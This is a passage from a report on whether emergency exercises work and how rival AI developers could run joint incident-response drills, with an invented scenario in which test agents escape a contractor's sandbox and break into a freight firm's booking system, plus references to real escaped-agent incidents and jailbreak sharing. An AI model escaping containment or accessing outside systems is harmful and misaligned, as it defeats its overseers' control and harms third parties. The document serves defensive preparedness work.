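| How good was its communication with outsiders? | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Did you follow the major incident plan? | 79% yes | 79% yes |
| Do you know how the plan's faults will be dealt with? | 89% yes | 62% yes |

The researchers compared the two groups on eighteen ratings of the response, including the first four in the table. Only the rating of personal training differed by more than chance could easily explain. People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but did not think that they or their organisations had performed better.

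The exercises may have made little difference on the night, or they may have helped everyone, including staff who did not attend. The new plan sent ten patients to a hospital whether or not a given nurse had attended Socrates, and interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had been there. A survey comparing two people in the same emergency department cannot detect a benefit that they share. Researchers would need to compare the city with a similar one that had suffered a similar attack without exercising first. The sample was also small, and the researchers suspect that their rating scale was too coarse to show differences among experienced staff.

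Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That is too strong for a study based on self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey. Three of the researchers had worked for the public health department that delivered the exercises, though not in the teams that ran them. The interviews are more convincing than the scores because they describe specific decisions that people made differently. The study covers only part of the response, since it did not include the police or the fire service, whose work that night drew heavy criticism. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists a later tabletop exercise, Socrates 2, held partly to check that the lessons of the attack had been learnt.

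Manchester was also lucky that its exercises had closely resembled the attack and were still fresh in people's minds. One staff member recalled panicking for the first couple of minutes, then finding the card that listed their tasks and working "like clockwork". The same person doubted that it would have gone so well six months after the exercise, and no one knows how quickly the benefit fades.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

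In July 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning for an invented hurricane hitting New Orleans (FEMA, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes*, 2004). In the scenario, water topped the levees protecting the city, more than a million people fled, and as many as 60,000 died. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and crowds sat in shelters without enough food or water, as they had in the scenario.

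The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing on the exercise, describes how the exercise was scaled back before it took place. Louisiana asked for it in 2000. After delays, FEMA cut the funding, and the state responded by leaving out evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees might break, as they did in August 2005, instead of only overflowing. Susan Collins, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the exercise had led FEMA to believe that Louisiana had evacuation under control. If so, the exercise did some harm, because it reassured people about a problem it had not covered.

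Officials had meant Pam to be the first of several sessions. FEMA and the state postponed a follow-up planned for September 2004, and the main workshops did not resume until late July 2005. According to a presentation to EIIP (2005), an online forum for emergency managers, the plan was still "a version 1.0" on 24 August, five days before Katrina struck, and the presenter thought that responding to Katrina required version 10.0.

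Some of the work from the Hurricane Pam exercise did help in the response to Hurricane Katrina. Louisiana's National Guard used lessons from Pam on storing and handing out food and water, and the state health department used methods from the exercise to assess people brought in by rescuers. Two days before landfall, FEMA staff also compared the forecast with Pam and reported that Katrina would be worse. This was a good measure of the danger, but the agencies did not act on the warning quickly enough. Government Executive's *Disaster Drills* (2006) also noted the successes, though by then many people saw Pam as a symbol of how little exercises achieve.

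The Pam exercise predicted much of what happened, so it would be unfair to call it simply a failure. The failure came from narrowing the scenario and from doing too little planning in the year that followed.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016, the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The organisers' report concluded that the country's plans were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020, three months into the first lockdown. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 were incomplete when Covid-19 arrived. These included expanding social care and checking that staff's protective masks fitted, which would have been as useful against a coronavirus as against flu.

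The Inquiry gave several reasons why the work had stopped. The board of officials responsible for it was two years behind schedule by early 2020. Civil servants had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, which planned for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Welsh officials had waited for the British government to revise its flu strategy first, and Scotland's equivalent board did not meet for seven months. The Inquiry also blamed bureaucracy and staff turnover. Officials wrote guidance instead of building the capacity it described, and people who remembered earlier exercises moved on. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly raised the same points about testing, border controls and hospital capacity.

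Local councils, which are responsible for much of social care, were not told the findings of Cygnus, according to evidence to the Inquiry that Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported for a local government magazine. Keeping exercise reports private is a problem when the people who must fix the weaknesses work for other organisations.

The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. This seems likely but can't be tested, and there is some evidence against it. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had itself helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about medical supply chains. The Inquiry also found that the national strategy concentrated on flu and gave too little thought to preventing a pandemic's spread, so acting on every lesson from a flu exercise would have left part of that problem in place.

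Crimson Contagion, an American pandemic flu exercise, went much the same way in 2019. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington state, noted its similarity to Pam and remarked that "lessons learned" almost always turn out to be "lessons observed", because nobody acts on them.

AI developers also have urgent work, such as the launch of a new model, that can displace follow-up from an exercise as Yellowhammer did. An engineer who has promised to build a shared contact system by March may well spend March on the launch instead. Staff also move between AI companies often, so whoever takes over the task may not have attended the exercise that prompted it.

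### Why it is hard to credit the exercise

Organisations that choose to exercise are probably better prepared to begin with. Even within one hospital, the people who attend may be the keenest. In the Manchester study, those who had exercised and those who had not had similar experience, averaging 8.6 and 9.4 years respectively, but a survey can't easily measure keenness. One doctor remarked that some consultants had wanted to take part in the exercises and had then responded on the night. Among AI developers, a company that sends a full team to a voluntary exercise will usually have an incident team already. If it later handles a real incident better than a company that stayed away, the exercise may explain little of the difference.

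Organisers also tend to choose scenarios that the players can manage. Money and time limit what they can include, as with Pam, and sometimes they want to spare a participant embarrassment. A good performance then shows that the players can handle the chosen scenario, but not necessarily a harder one. In an exercise for AI developers, organisers would be tempted to leave out an agent that the company cannot find or switch off. If the facilitator lets the first shutdown command work, the players will spend the rest of the exercise on press statements and leave thinking that containment is easy.

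The people who run an exercise usually write the report on it, and they have reason to think it worthwhile because they may need funding for the next one. CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations* cites British government guidance that an unexercised plan can inspire "false confidence". Exercising a plan can also create false confidence if only the organisers judge the exercise.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Researchers studied Manchester because two exercises had come just before a similar attack, and senators studied Pam because a similar storm followed it. Exercises followed by a quite different emergency, or by none, are seldom studied. The known cases may therefore exaggerate both how much exercises can help and how badly organisations ignore them.

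In a better study, a health service could randomly choose twenty of forty hospitals to hold an exercise in the spring, then run the same unannounced test at all forty in the summer. There are only half a dozen large AI developers, which is too few for this design. They could still take simple measurements before and after an exercise, such as how many minutes an unexpected caller needs to reach someone at each company who can stop an agent.

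### Talking or acting

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the Manchester study. There seems to be no sound published comparison of how organisations responded to a cyberattack depending on whether they had rehearsed a similar one. OpenAI attended CISA's first AI tabletop exercise two years before its own serious incident, but no public account seems to connect the two. People therefore argue about the best kind of cyber exercise mostly from experience.

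In the CyberScoop commentary *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue that civilian agencies should copy the armed forces, whose units practise under conditions close to combat. They say that plans change quickly once an attacker does something unexpected, and that a multiple-choice exam cannot show how an analyst will cope. They therefore recommend that leaders give analysts comparable practical tasks over time and record their speed and accuracy.

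In NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, held in the week before 5 December 2026, about 1,800 people from 34 countries spent seven days defending simulated versions of their own national systems against a team of NATO hackers, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). A map showed whose electricity grid was still working. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes and then recovered, which is a much more informative result than a questionnaire. But the exercise needed about 200 leaders in Tallinn and a specialised military facility.

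Tabletops are much cheaper, which helps explain why they are so common. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* reports that 86 per cent of countries use them. They suit questions of authority and contact, such as who may disable an account and whose number to call. Some of the gaps that West and Gologorsky say realistic exercises exposed, such as contacts missing from the documented procedure, could have come up in a tabletop. But the discussion may lack a purpose. Brian Donohue, a security researcher quoted by Hurley in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, says that many groups end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable result.

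Tabletop exercises, in which players only talk through their response, will probably miss some faults. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a commentary by Kathy Hsu, describes a hypothetical company that detects an intruder and notifies a federal agency, but leaves out the technical evidence the agency needs to act. In a tabletop, a player would say "we send the logs to the FBI" and the facilitator would move on. The participants would learn that a file is useless only if one of them sent it and another tried to open it.

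The Manchester study offers some evidence on the dispute. Of the 28 survey respondents who attended Socrates, the real-time exercise, 24 (86 per cent) said it had made a difference to their response. Of the 13 who attended Elsa, the tabletop, five (38 per cent) said the same. The gap favours the real-time exercise, but the researchers say they could not compare the two kinds properly. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most respondents had hands-on jobs that night, so the tabletop may have helped people whom the survey largely missed.

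Socrates was also fairly modest. It used the Emergo Train System, in which staff move symbols for patients and equipment around on boards while the clock runs. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of such methods and found that they offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Manchester study, so the support is not entirely independent, but it fits what people said about Socrates. The players did their own jobs against the clock, which may matter more than expensive staging. AI developers could do something similar with real telephones, real duty staff and an invented set of logs.

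### What improves, and how sure we can be

We can be fairly confident that people leave a decent exercise knowing more about the plan, their own role and the people they would work with. Many studies point that way, and they are unlikely to all be wrong. It is less certain whether people then act differently in a real emergency. The Manchester response is a good reason to think that they can, at least when the emergency resembles the exercise and comes within a couple of months, but nobody has shown how often this happens. There is hardly any direct evidence that exercises reduce harm, such as deaths in a disaster or data stolen in a break-in, although some Manchester staff believe that theirs saved lives.

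Of these benefits, rival AI developers can most safely expect to learn whom to ask and what to ask for in an incident. Hand-offs in July 2026 were slow partly because companies did not know this, and people can learn it in an afternoon. The evidence gives much less reason to expect an exercise to make a company better at finding a hidden agent.

Follow-up probably decides how much of the benefit lasts. In Manchester, staff fixed the faults in the blood supply within weeks, so the improvements were in place for everyone on the night of the attack, including people who had never heard of the Socrates exercise. After the Pam and Cygnus exercises, much of the work was left for a later meeting. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry now wants British governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and a plan setting out who will do what within six months. Publication would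 let outsiders notice when the work stops. The Inquiry makes an exception for national security, and AI developers would want a similar one.

A published plan may never be carried out, so Hsu's commentary recommends testing each correction afterwards. If an exercise shows that a developer cannot stop its agents at a weekend, the organisers could ask the company to try again on a Saturday a month later, without inviting all the other participants.

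## How would an exercise among rival AI developers be designed and run?

The FEMA and NIST guides to exercises together cover most of the steps a group of AI developers would need. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* suits events with many organisations and is still current. In June 2026 FEMA proposed to keep its standard forms for after-action reports (Federal Register, 2026). In the NIST guide, Grance and colleagues give more practical advice about time. However, AI developers would have to change something at nearly every step because they compete for customers, unlike the state, local and tribal governments that fill in FEMA's forms.

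Researchers have started to ask for exercises of this kind, though none seems to have published a script for one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers and outside testers report dangerous findings to a government clearing house. Expert groups would respond from playbooks agreed in advance, for example by isolating a network or revoking access. Mehta wants to test the scheme through exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Mehta is partly concerned that a trick for misusing one company's agents may work on similar agents elsewhere before any single company can respond through its own review.

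For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would improve AI security most. Incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, the contractor in the July incidents, and the paper discloses that some recommendations could bring Irregular business. The recommendations it lists concern testing, auditing, standards and partnerships with government, so the conflict probably matters less for the ranking of playbooks.

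### Objectives and players

Planners should choose the objectives before the scenario. FEMA's example of a good objective requires a city's staff to send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of learning of it. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* breaks a performance target into a task, its size and a time limit. An AI version might require a developer to tell the one outside firm affected and all the contractor's customers within 60 minutes of the developer's first alarm. Rival companies will be tempted to settle for "improve coordination", which is too vague for anyone to fail.

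Rivals should also limit the joint objectives to hand-offs between participants. How quickly a company can find every running copy of its own agent is important, but that information is sensitive and the company can measure it internally.

Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate tabletop exercises before a combined one. AI developers could hold the separate rounds privately, so that a duty engineer who lacks the authority to stop a test finds that out before competitors are watching. For the joint event, each company might send the duty engineer, someone with that authority, a press officer and a lawyer. The lawyer should take part because, in a real incident, the engineers' messages to outsiders will probably wait for the lawyer's approval.

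The people who write the exercise normally don't play, since they know what is coming. FEMA calls them "trusted agents". Each developer would want one of its own people among them, but that person could tip off colleagues or object to scripted events ("injects") that would embarrass them. A sensible rule would let planners object to an inject because it would expose a secret, but not because it is too hard.

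FEMA describes up to five planning meetings and wants no major changes at or after the last one. Grance and colleagues allow at least one month to plan a simple tabletop and at least three for a complex one. Because lawyers from several companies and two governments would read every draft, three months seems the realistic minimum for a first joint exercise.

### Drawing the scenario from a hazard analysis

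Planners can find a scenario more systematically through hazard analysis than by asking a few experts what worries them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other dangerous industries to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders.

The analyst first lists the losses that matter and the situations that could lead to them. Mylius listed 18 such situations for the research agent. The analyst then draws a diagram of who can give orders to whom, and asks what would happen if each order were not given, given wrongly, given at the wrong moment, or kept in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

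Mylius treated the company as the whole system and left the internet outside it. A joint exercise needs a wider diagram that includes the contractor, the affected firm and the officials. Each developer can still appear as a single box, so no developer has to show its rivals how its monitoring works. The table's middle column gives Mylius's own example, and the right-hand column applies the same questions to a hand-off between companies.

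| What goes wrong | Developer's team shuts an agent down | Contractor warns its other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | The agent goes on leaking data | The other customers go on testing |
| Somebody does it wrongly | The team stops an agent that leaked nothing | The warning blames a model that did nothing |
| Wrong time | The shutdown comes late | The warning arrives after another company's agent has also got out |
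| Wrong duration | The agent stays off long after the repair | Nobody withdraws the warning, and tests stay stopped |

Each entry in the right-hand column could become an inject. Scenario writers can easily overlook the second and fourth because they usually worry about too little warning rather than too much.

A full analysis can take months. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found faults behind at least four major incidents. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented those incidents. Planners who need only one scenario could stop after a few days. Mylius took the situations from an existing list of threats, so planners using this method could easily miss a danger that nobody had listed.

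The scenario probably shouldn't include an attacker. In-Q-Tel examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per cent were unintentional. Most of those incidents happened before AI agents could do much, but no criminal was directing the agents that caused trouble in July 2026.

Rivals will want invented companies, models and logs, so that nobody has to discuss a real product. But an exercise that used only invented companies would not test any real company's night shift. A workable compromise is to invent the technology and the victim but use the real duty staff, their real phone numbers and the real limits on their authority.

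### Writing the injects

The controllers keep a master list of events. For each one, FEMA suggests recording the scenario time, who appears to send the message, how it arrives, who receives it, its content, what the player should do next and which objective it tests. If the players act sooner than scripted, the controllers note the time and let them carry on.

The list can also include contingency injects, which controllers release only if the players miss a step that the rest of the scenario depends on. These matter more among rivals, because a cautious legal team could halt the exercise by telling its company's engineers to say nothing. The controllers should record each one they use, since it marks a failed hand-off.

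A separate document, the "ground truth", sets out what has really happened in the scenario. FEMA lists it among the papers for all participants, but in an exercise about who tells whom, only the controllers should have it. Each team should get only the facts its real counterpart would have. CISA did something similar in 2024 when it withheld the earlier stages from officials.

### Ground rules among competitors

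Every message should be clearly marked as part of the exercise, as FEMA advises. A stray email about an escaped agent could alarm customers or investors, and an automated system that reads the duty mailbox might act on it. The players also need an agreed phrase that means "this one is real", because they would also handle a genuine incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after a genuine alarm. FEMA also asks planners to decide beforehand how to stop the exercise in an emergency.

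Competition law limits what rivals may discuss, so players may not mention real model names, launch dates, computing capacity or customers. A lawyer who works for none of the companies should sit in the room and interrupt anyone who does. The companies' own lawyers have a separate role as players, approving messages.

Sealed answers let a company learn about its own readiness without revealing it to rivals. Before anyone discusses an inject (a new event in the scenario), each team writes down what its company could really do and how long it would take. The team takes the paper home and compares it with how the day went. The note-taker could publish an average, but if three companies average 40 minutes, the one that took 20 can work out that the other two took 100 in total. Publishing only whether all the companies met a target time is safer.

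The facilitator and the note-taker should come from outside all the developers. Grance and colleagues want both to know the players' plans thoroughly, but few companies would give a complete incident plan to someone who works with their competitors. Each company could instead supply one page listing who may stop a test, who may call an outsider and who approves a public statement. FEMA also has planners decide early whether to record the proceedings. Rivals will almost certainly refuse to be recorded, so the main evidence will be the times of calls and emails.

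FEMA suggests placing a liaison from every organisation in the control room. In an exercise among rivals, each liaison would watch competitors' teams struggle for three hours, so liaisons should either stay out of the control room or see only their own team's messages.

Officials are more useful as players than as observers, and journalists should not attend. Other developers may ask to watch, which would let them see their rivals' weak points without showing their own. The organisers could require any developer that watches one exercise to play in the next.

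### From the debrief to the retest

FEMA recommends a hotwash, which is a discussion among players right after the exercise, and a separate debrief for controllers and evaluators. Rival companies should also hold a private hotwash for each team before the joint one, while people are still willing to admit that they didn't know whom to ask. The joint meeting can then cover only what each team sent, when it arrived and whether the other side could use it.

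The analysis divides similarly. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* separates event reconstruction, which establishes who did what and when, from root cause analysis, which asks why. The companies can reconstruct events together, because each message already has a sender and a recipient. The reasons usually lie inside one company, such as a manager's fear of waking a director. That company can investigate them internally and needs to tell the others only what it will change.

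The evaluators circulate a draft report, senior leaders confirm it, and an after-action meeting settles the corrections. An exercise among rivals should produce one short group report and a private annex for each company. Companies should be able to correct factual errors and remove their own secrets, but not change scores, and the report should disclose any such cuts. OpenAI and METR reached a similar arrangement in August. Writing the reports takes time. FEMA estimates that governments will spend 14,458 hours a year on 471 responses, or about 31 hours each, although the figure also covers two simpler forms.

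FEMA's example of a good correction is a seminar, with a date for each step, to clear up confusion about who does what after a chemical spill. But holding a seminar doesn't show that the confusion has gone. AI developers could instead rerun only the hand-off that failed, changing the facts so that nobody can recite the old answers.

### Exercise Lowtide, an invented example

Everything in this example is invented. Three developers, Alder and Cedar from the US and Birch from Britain, send their models to the same testing contractor, Pike, which runs them in one shared environment that should have no internet connection. The other teams are Marlow Freight, a British haulage firm that has never dealt with an AI developer, and one duty official each from the American and British governments. The seven teams sit in separate rooms and communicate only by telephone and email. Play lasts two and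 a half hours in real time, followed by half an hour of discussion.

Only the controllers know the full story. Pike's environment does have a live connection. An agent running on Alder's model has opened an account in Marlow's booking system and read some customers' records. Later, an agent running on Cedar's model found that account and opened another. Birch's models have done nothing wrong, but Birch has no way of knowing that. The script leaves out how the agents got in because it doesn't affect the players' decisions.

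| Team | What it can know at first | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | An unknown account, the records it read, the times | That the intruder is an AI agent in a test |
| Alder | Odd outside traffic from one of its test runs | The victim's name |
| Birch | A list of its own runs, all apparently normal | That anything has happened |
| Cedar | Logs that name Marlow and show an account its agent didn't open | Whose agent opened that account |
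| Pike | The fault in the environment, and who ran tests when | What the agents did outside |
| US official | Contacts at Alder and Cedar | Any report |
| British official | Contacts at Birch | Any link between a local break-in and AI |

The controllers release eight injects. A team can look at its own logs only after the inject that draws attention to them.

| Minute | Recipient | News | Decision it forces |
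|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marlow | A strange account is reading customer bookings | Close it now, or watch it for a while to learn more? |
| 10 | Alder | A monitor flags outside traffic from a test at Pike | Who may stop the test, and does anybody ring Pike? |
| 25 | Pike | An engineer finds the live connection | Which customers to warn, before knowing whose model did what? |
| 45 | Cedar | Logs show that its agent opened an account at Marlow after using somebody else's | Tell Marlow, although the story also exposes an unknown rival? |
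| 60 | British official | Police pass on Marlow's complaint about criminals | Is this an ordinary crime, and is it worth asking the Americans? |
| 80 | Alder, Cedar, Pike, Marlow | A journalist asks whether an AI has hacked a haulage firm, and wants a reply in 20 minutes | What to say, and whether to compare facts first? |
| 105 | Marlow | A second unknown account turns up, still open | Whose assurance that the incident is over should it believe? |
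| 130 | Pike, Birch | Birch wants its tests to resume, because a product launch depends on them | What proof of repair is enough, and who signs? |

Marlow first has to choose between surveillance and interdiction, a decision that In-Q-Tel wants every organisation's AI incident policy to cover. The last inject concerns the period after the shutdown. In-Q-Tel warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and wants each system to have a plan for that period before deployment. Pike may not have one for an environment that three customers share.

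The controllers also have one contingency inject. If nobody has told Marlow by minute 70 that its intruder was a test agent, they pose as Marlow's cloud provider and forward Marlow's complaint to Alder.

### Scoring one run

Suppose the teams play Lowtide once. Alder's engineer stops the suspicious test at minute 22. Pike warns Alder at minute 31, shuts the whole environment at minute 41 and warns Cedar at minute 49. Pike doesn't suspect Birch, so it tells Birch nothing until minute 92. In the meantime, Birch's staff see their tests fail and spend an hour trying to restart them.

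Alder informs the US official at minute 58. The British official, who has only the police report, treats the matter as an ordinary crime until the US official mentions the agents at minute 88. Cedar has known Marlow's name since minute 45, but its lawyer can't decide whether a call would amount to accusing a competitor. The controllers eventually use the contingency inject. Alder matches the times in Marlow's complaint with its own logs, waits for its lawyer and calls Marlow at minute 96. Cedar calls at minute 118, after Marlow has found the second account on its own.

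| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes from a developer's first alarm until Marlow hears that a test agent was responsible | 60 | 86 |
| Teams that know an AI agent is involved within 60 minutes of that alarm | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Minutes from Pike's discovery until it closes the environment | 20 | 16 |
| Customers that Pike warns within 30 minutes of its discovery | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
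| Public statements that another team's facts contradict | 0 | 2 |
| Calls that reach somebody able to act within five minutes | 9 in 10 | 9 of 14 |

The two wrong statements were both replies to the journalist, in which Marlow blamed criminals and Alder wrote that only one agent had been involved. Cedar's logs could have corrected both. The 86-minute time also makes the players look better than they were, because the controllers had to step in at minute 70. Without that prompt, Marlow might have waited much longer.

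The containment went well and the communication did not, so the corrections should concentrate on communication:

| Finding | Cause | Correction, owner and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow heard late | Cedar had no approved wording that left out the other developer | Cedar's lawyer drafts a short notice that names only the sender, and the other two developers adopt it, within 30 days | On a Saturday, a duty lawyer at each company gets a new case and has 15 minutes to release the notice |
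| Birch heard late | Pike warned only the customers it suspected | Pike's head of operations adopts one warning that goes to every customer of a shared environment at once, within 30 days | Pike sends an unannounced practice warning, and all three customers confirm it within half an hour |
| The British official heard late | The two governments had no shared duty number | The two officials exchange numbers and name deputies, within 14 days | One rings the other every month, at varying hours |
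| Two false public statements | Nobody compared facts before replying | The four press officers agree to state only what they have confirmed and to call the rest unknown, within 45 days | The next tabletop includes a new journalist with a shorter deadline |

A company could make any of these small fixes without disclosing anything valuable. In the group report, the first row might read only that one developer lacked approved wording, and only participants will know which one.

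The numbers come from a single run, and a different lawyer on duty at Cedar might have cut the delay by half an hour. The planners also chose the targets by judgement, since no published standard sets how fast an AI developer should warn an organisation it has no relationship with. Players may score better in the second run only because they remember the first, which is another reason to change the facts of the scenario between runs.

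Companies can also cheat on a speed target. Cedar could meet it by sending Marlow a vague email within five minutes. An evaluator should therefore ask Marlow after each notice whether it knows which account to close, and count the notice only if it does. The evaluator should also count wrong accusations, which is why the scenario includes Birch. Otherwise, companies could learn to raise the alarm quickly by suspecting everybody, which would improve their times but cause a lot of needless disruption.

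### Cheaper formats

Lowtide would occupy perhaps thirty people for half a day, after months of planning. HAIWIRE, In-Q-Tel's one-hour role-play, needs far less. Players draw a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and say how they would respond to each. A small group can finish a game in as little as twenty minutes. The *Rolls & Responders Game Manual* from NCSC, New Zealand's cyber security agency, describes a similar game that a volunteer from the organisation can facilitate, which would suit a firm like Marlow.

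These games get people talking, but a group in one room hears all the information at once, so nobody has to work out who else needs it. A random inject may also be irrelevant to the objective. Two developers could adapt HAIWIRE by sitting in separate rooms, connected by telephone, and drawing different injects for the same incident. That would take an afternoon to arrange and would rehearse at least one hand-off.

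Language models can stand in for players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which one model plays HAIWIRE alone in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. A user can describe each simulated player's character, such as a data scientist or a lawyer, and give each an incomplete record of events, as Lowtide requires. Planners could run a draft script twenty times overnight to find the injects that never force a decision, then ask the program about each run, for example whether anybody consulted a lawyer.

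The simulation had clear faults. When the program narrated the outcome of a turn, it sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that no player had stated. Results also depended heavily on how the players were described. In a game about two quarrelling countries, armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, in four of 20 when one was a hawk and in 14 of 20 when both were. If the planners of Lowtide described Cedar's lawyer as cautious, the simulated lawyer would delay the notice, but the delay would only reflect the description they wrote.

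*Human vs. Machine* (2024) tested language models as stand-ins for people on a larger scale. In the study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the same crisis separately. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in particular actions, and the models' choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the game. When a model had to write out a discussion among team members, the discussion kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". That is a serious fault in a stand-in for a player in Lowtide, where the difficulty comes from people who hesitate, mishear or disagree.

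Models may do better as assistants to human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025, in which six people each chose an AI adviser with a particular temperament. The players rated the game 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their adviser had suggested something they hadn't considered. Those figures seem to fit only if four of the six answered the survey, so they show little more than that a few players enjoyed the game. In an earlier trial, advisers the team had tailored to different people behaved much alike, and one small model kept drifting towards diplomacy whatever its assigned character.

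All of this work used models that are now well behind the best, and current ones would probably play more convincingly. Better models won't remove the main limit, because much of the value of a joint exercise comes from people learning whom to call, and they can't meet the duty officer of a simulated Cedar. In this industry, a planner who runs the script on a commercial model may also be sending it to one of the companies that will play. Hogan and Brennen ran a small open model on their own machine, which avoids that.

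The most promising use of models may be practice between joint exercises. Snow Globe lets people and models play together, so Alder's night shift could call a simulated Pike and a simulated Marlow once a month. The planners would have to instruct the simulated Marlow to doubt the caller, since a model may otherwise cooperate too readily.

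## What may competitors tell one another and the government?

In the Lowtide example, Cedar was slow to warn Marlow because its lawyer feared accusing a competitor. A real lawyer would also worry that competition law limits what rivals may agree on, that plaintiffs can demand a company's records, and that new laws in California and Europe require developers to report some incidents within days. A drill avoids most of these problems if the incident is invented, but they return when players discuss their real systems or agree on what they will all do next.

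### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement on sharing three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members may tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). They may share information about attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including clues about who is behind them. They may also share signs of "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act by itself.

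A member may use the information it receives for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security. Most are routine work, such as improving monitoring or testing models for dangerous abilities. One is incident response, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as strengthening response plans by working out procedures and countermeasures for particular threats "in advance". This suits a joint exercise, because planners could base a scenario on a real jailbreak that one member had reported to the others. It is less clear whether incident response covers a live emergency, but members may also use the information to detect threats and fix weaknesses, which is most of what engineers would need to do in the first hours.

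Escaped agents don't fit neatly into the three categories. The threats category covers attacks on models, but in July 2026 the models attacked other people's computers. The weaknesses category covers flaws in models, but the fault at the contractor Irregular was a live internet connection in a test environment. A member could still report an escape under capabilities of concern, as evidence of a model's autonomy. It would be simpler to add a category for control incidents and near-misses. Participants would probably see the need for one in a tabletop exercise where they had to ask whether the agreement covers an escape.

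The Frontier Model Forum is pleased with the first year of its information-sharing agreement. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used them to improve their models. The Forum also used the material to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either a researcher or a criminal. The report gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the six companies exchange warnings. The events of July don't look encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in the agreement for sixteen months, but Anthropic was prompted to search its records by OpenAI's public notice.

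Governments are not part of the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them, and it also wants to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. So in a joint exercise, one member could describe a real jailbreak to another, but neither could assume it was allowed to tell the officials or contractors taking part. The planners would have to remove the details or ask the company that supplied them for permission.

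### Colour labels and unattributed remarks

Security teams usually settle such questions with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, and its 2022 edition has four colours and a stricter version of one of them. Whoever supplies the information picks the label, and a recipient who wants to pass it further has to ask. Among rival developers the labels might work like this:

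| Label | Who may have it | Possible use in an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in that meeting or conversation | How long one company really needs to stop all its agents |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The group's score sheet |
| AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it | A fault in a shared test environment |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not public channels | Lessons for other developers and testers |
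| CLEAR | Anybody | The scenario, once everyone has played it |

RED can do harm, even though it seems the obvious choice for competitors. An engineer who learns under RED that a contractor's test environment is open to the internet is not allowed to tell a colleague who is about to start a test there. Planners should keep RED for information that nobody beyond its recipients has to act on.

A label also limits only how far information travels, so a rival can misuse it without sharing it outside the company. Suppose a security engineer at one company hears that a competitor cannot shut down its agents at weekends. Under AMBER, the engineer may tell colleagues who need to know, and a sales manager would probably claim to need to know. The Forum's list of permitted uses addresses this problem better than any colour label. Competitors need limits on both sharing and use, and they need them in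 a signed agreement, because the protocol is a convention and ignoring it breaks no contract.

Organisers often hold discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. With only six developers taking part, leaving out names does little to hide who said what. An outside note-taker should therefore also remove dates, sizes and suppliers, merge similar remarks, and let every team check the notes before they are shared. The rule doesn't hide speakers from competitors in the room, so the most sensitive answers should stay in each team's sealed envelope.

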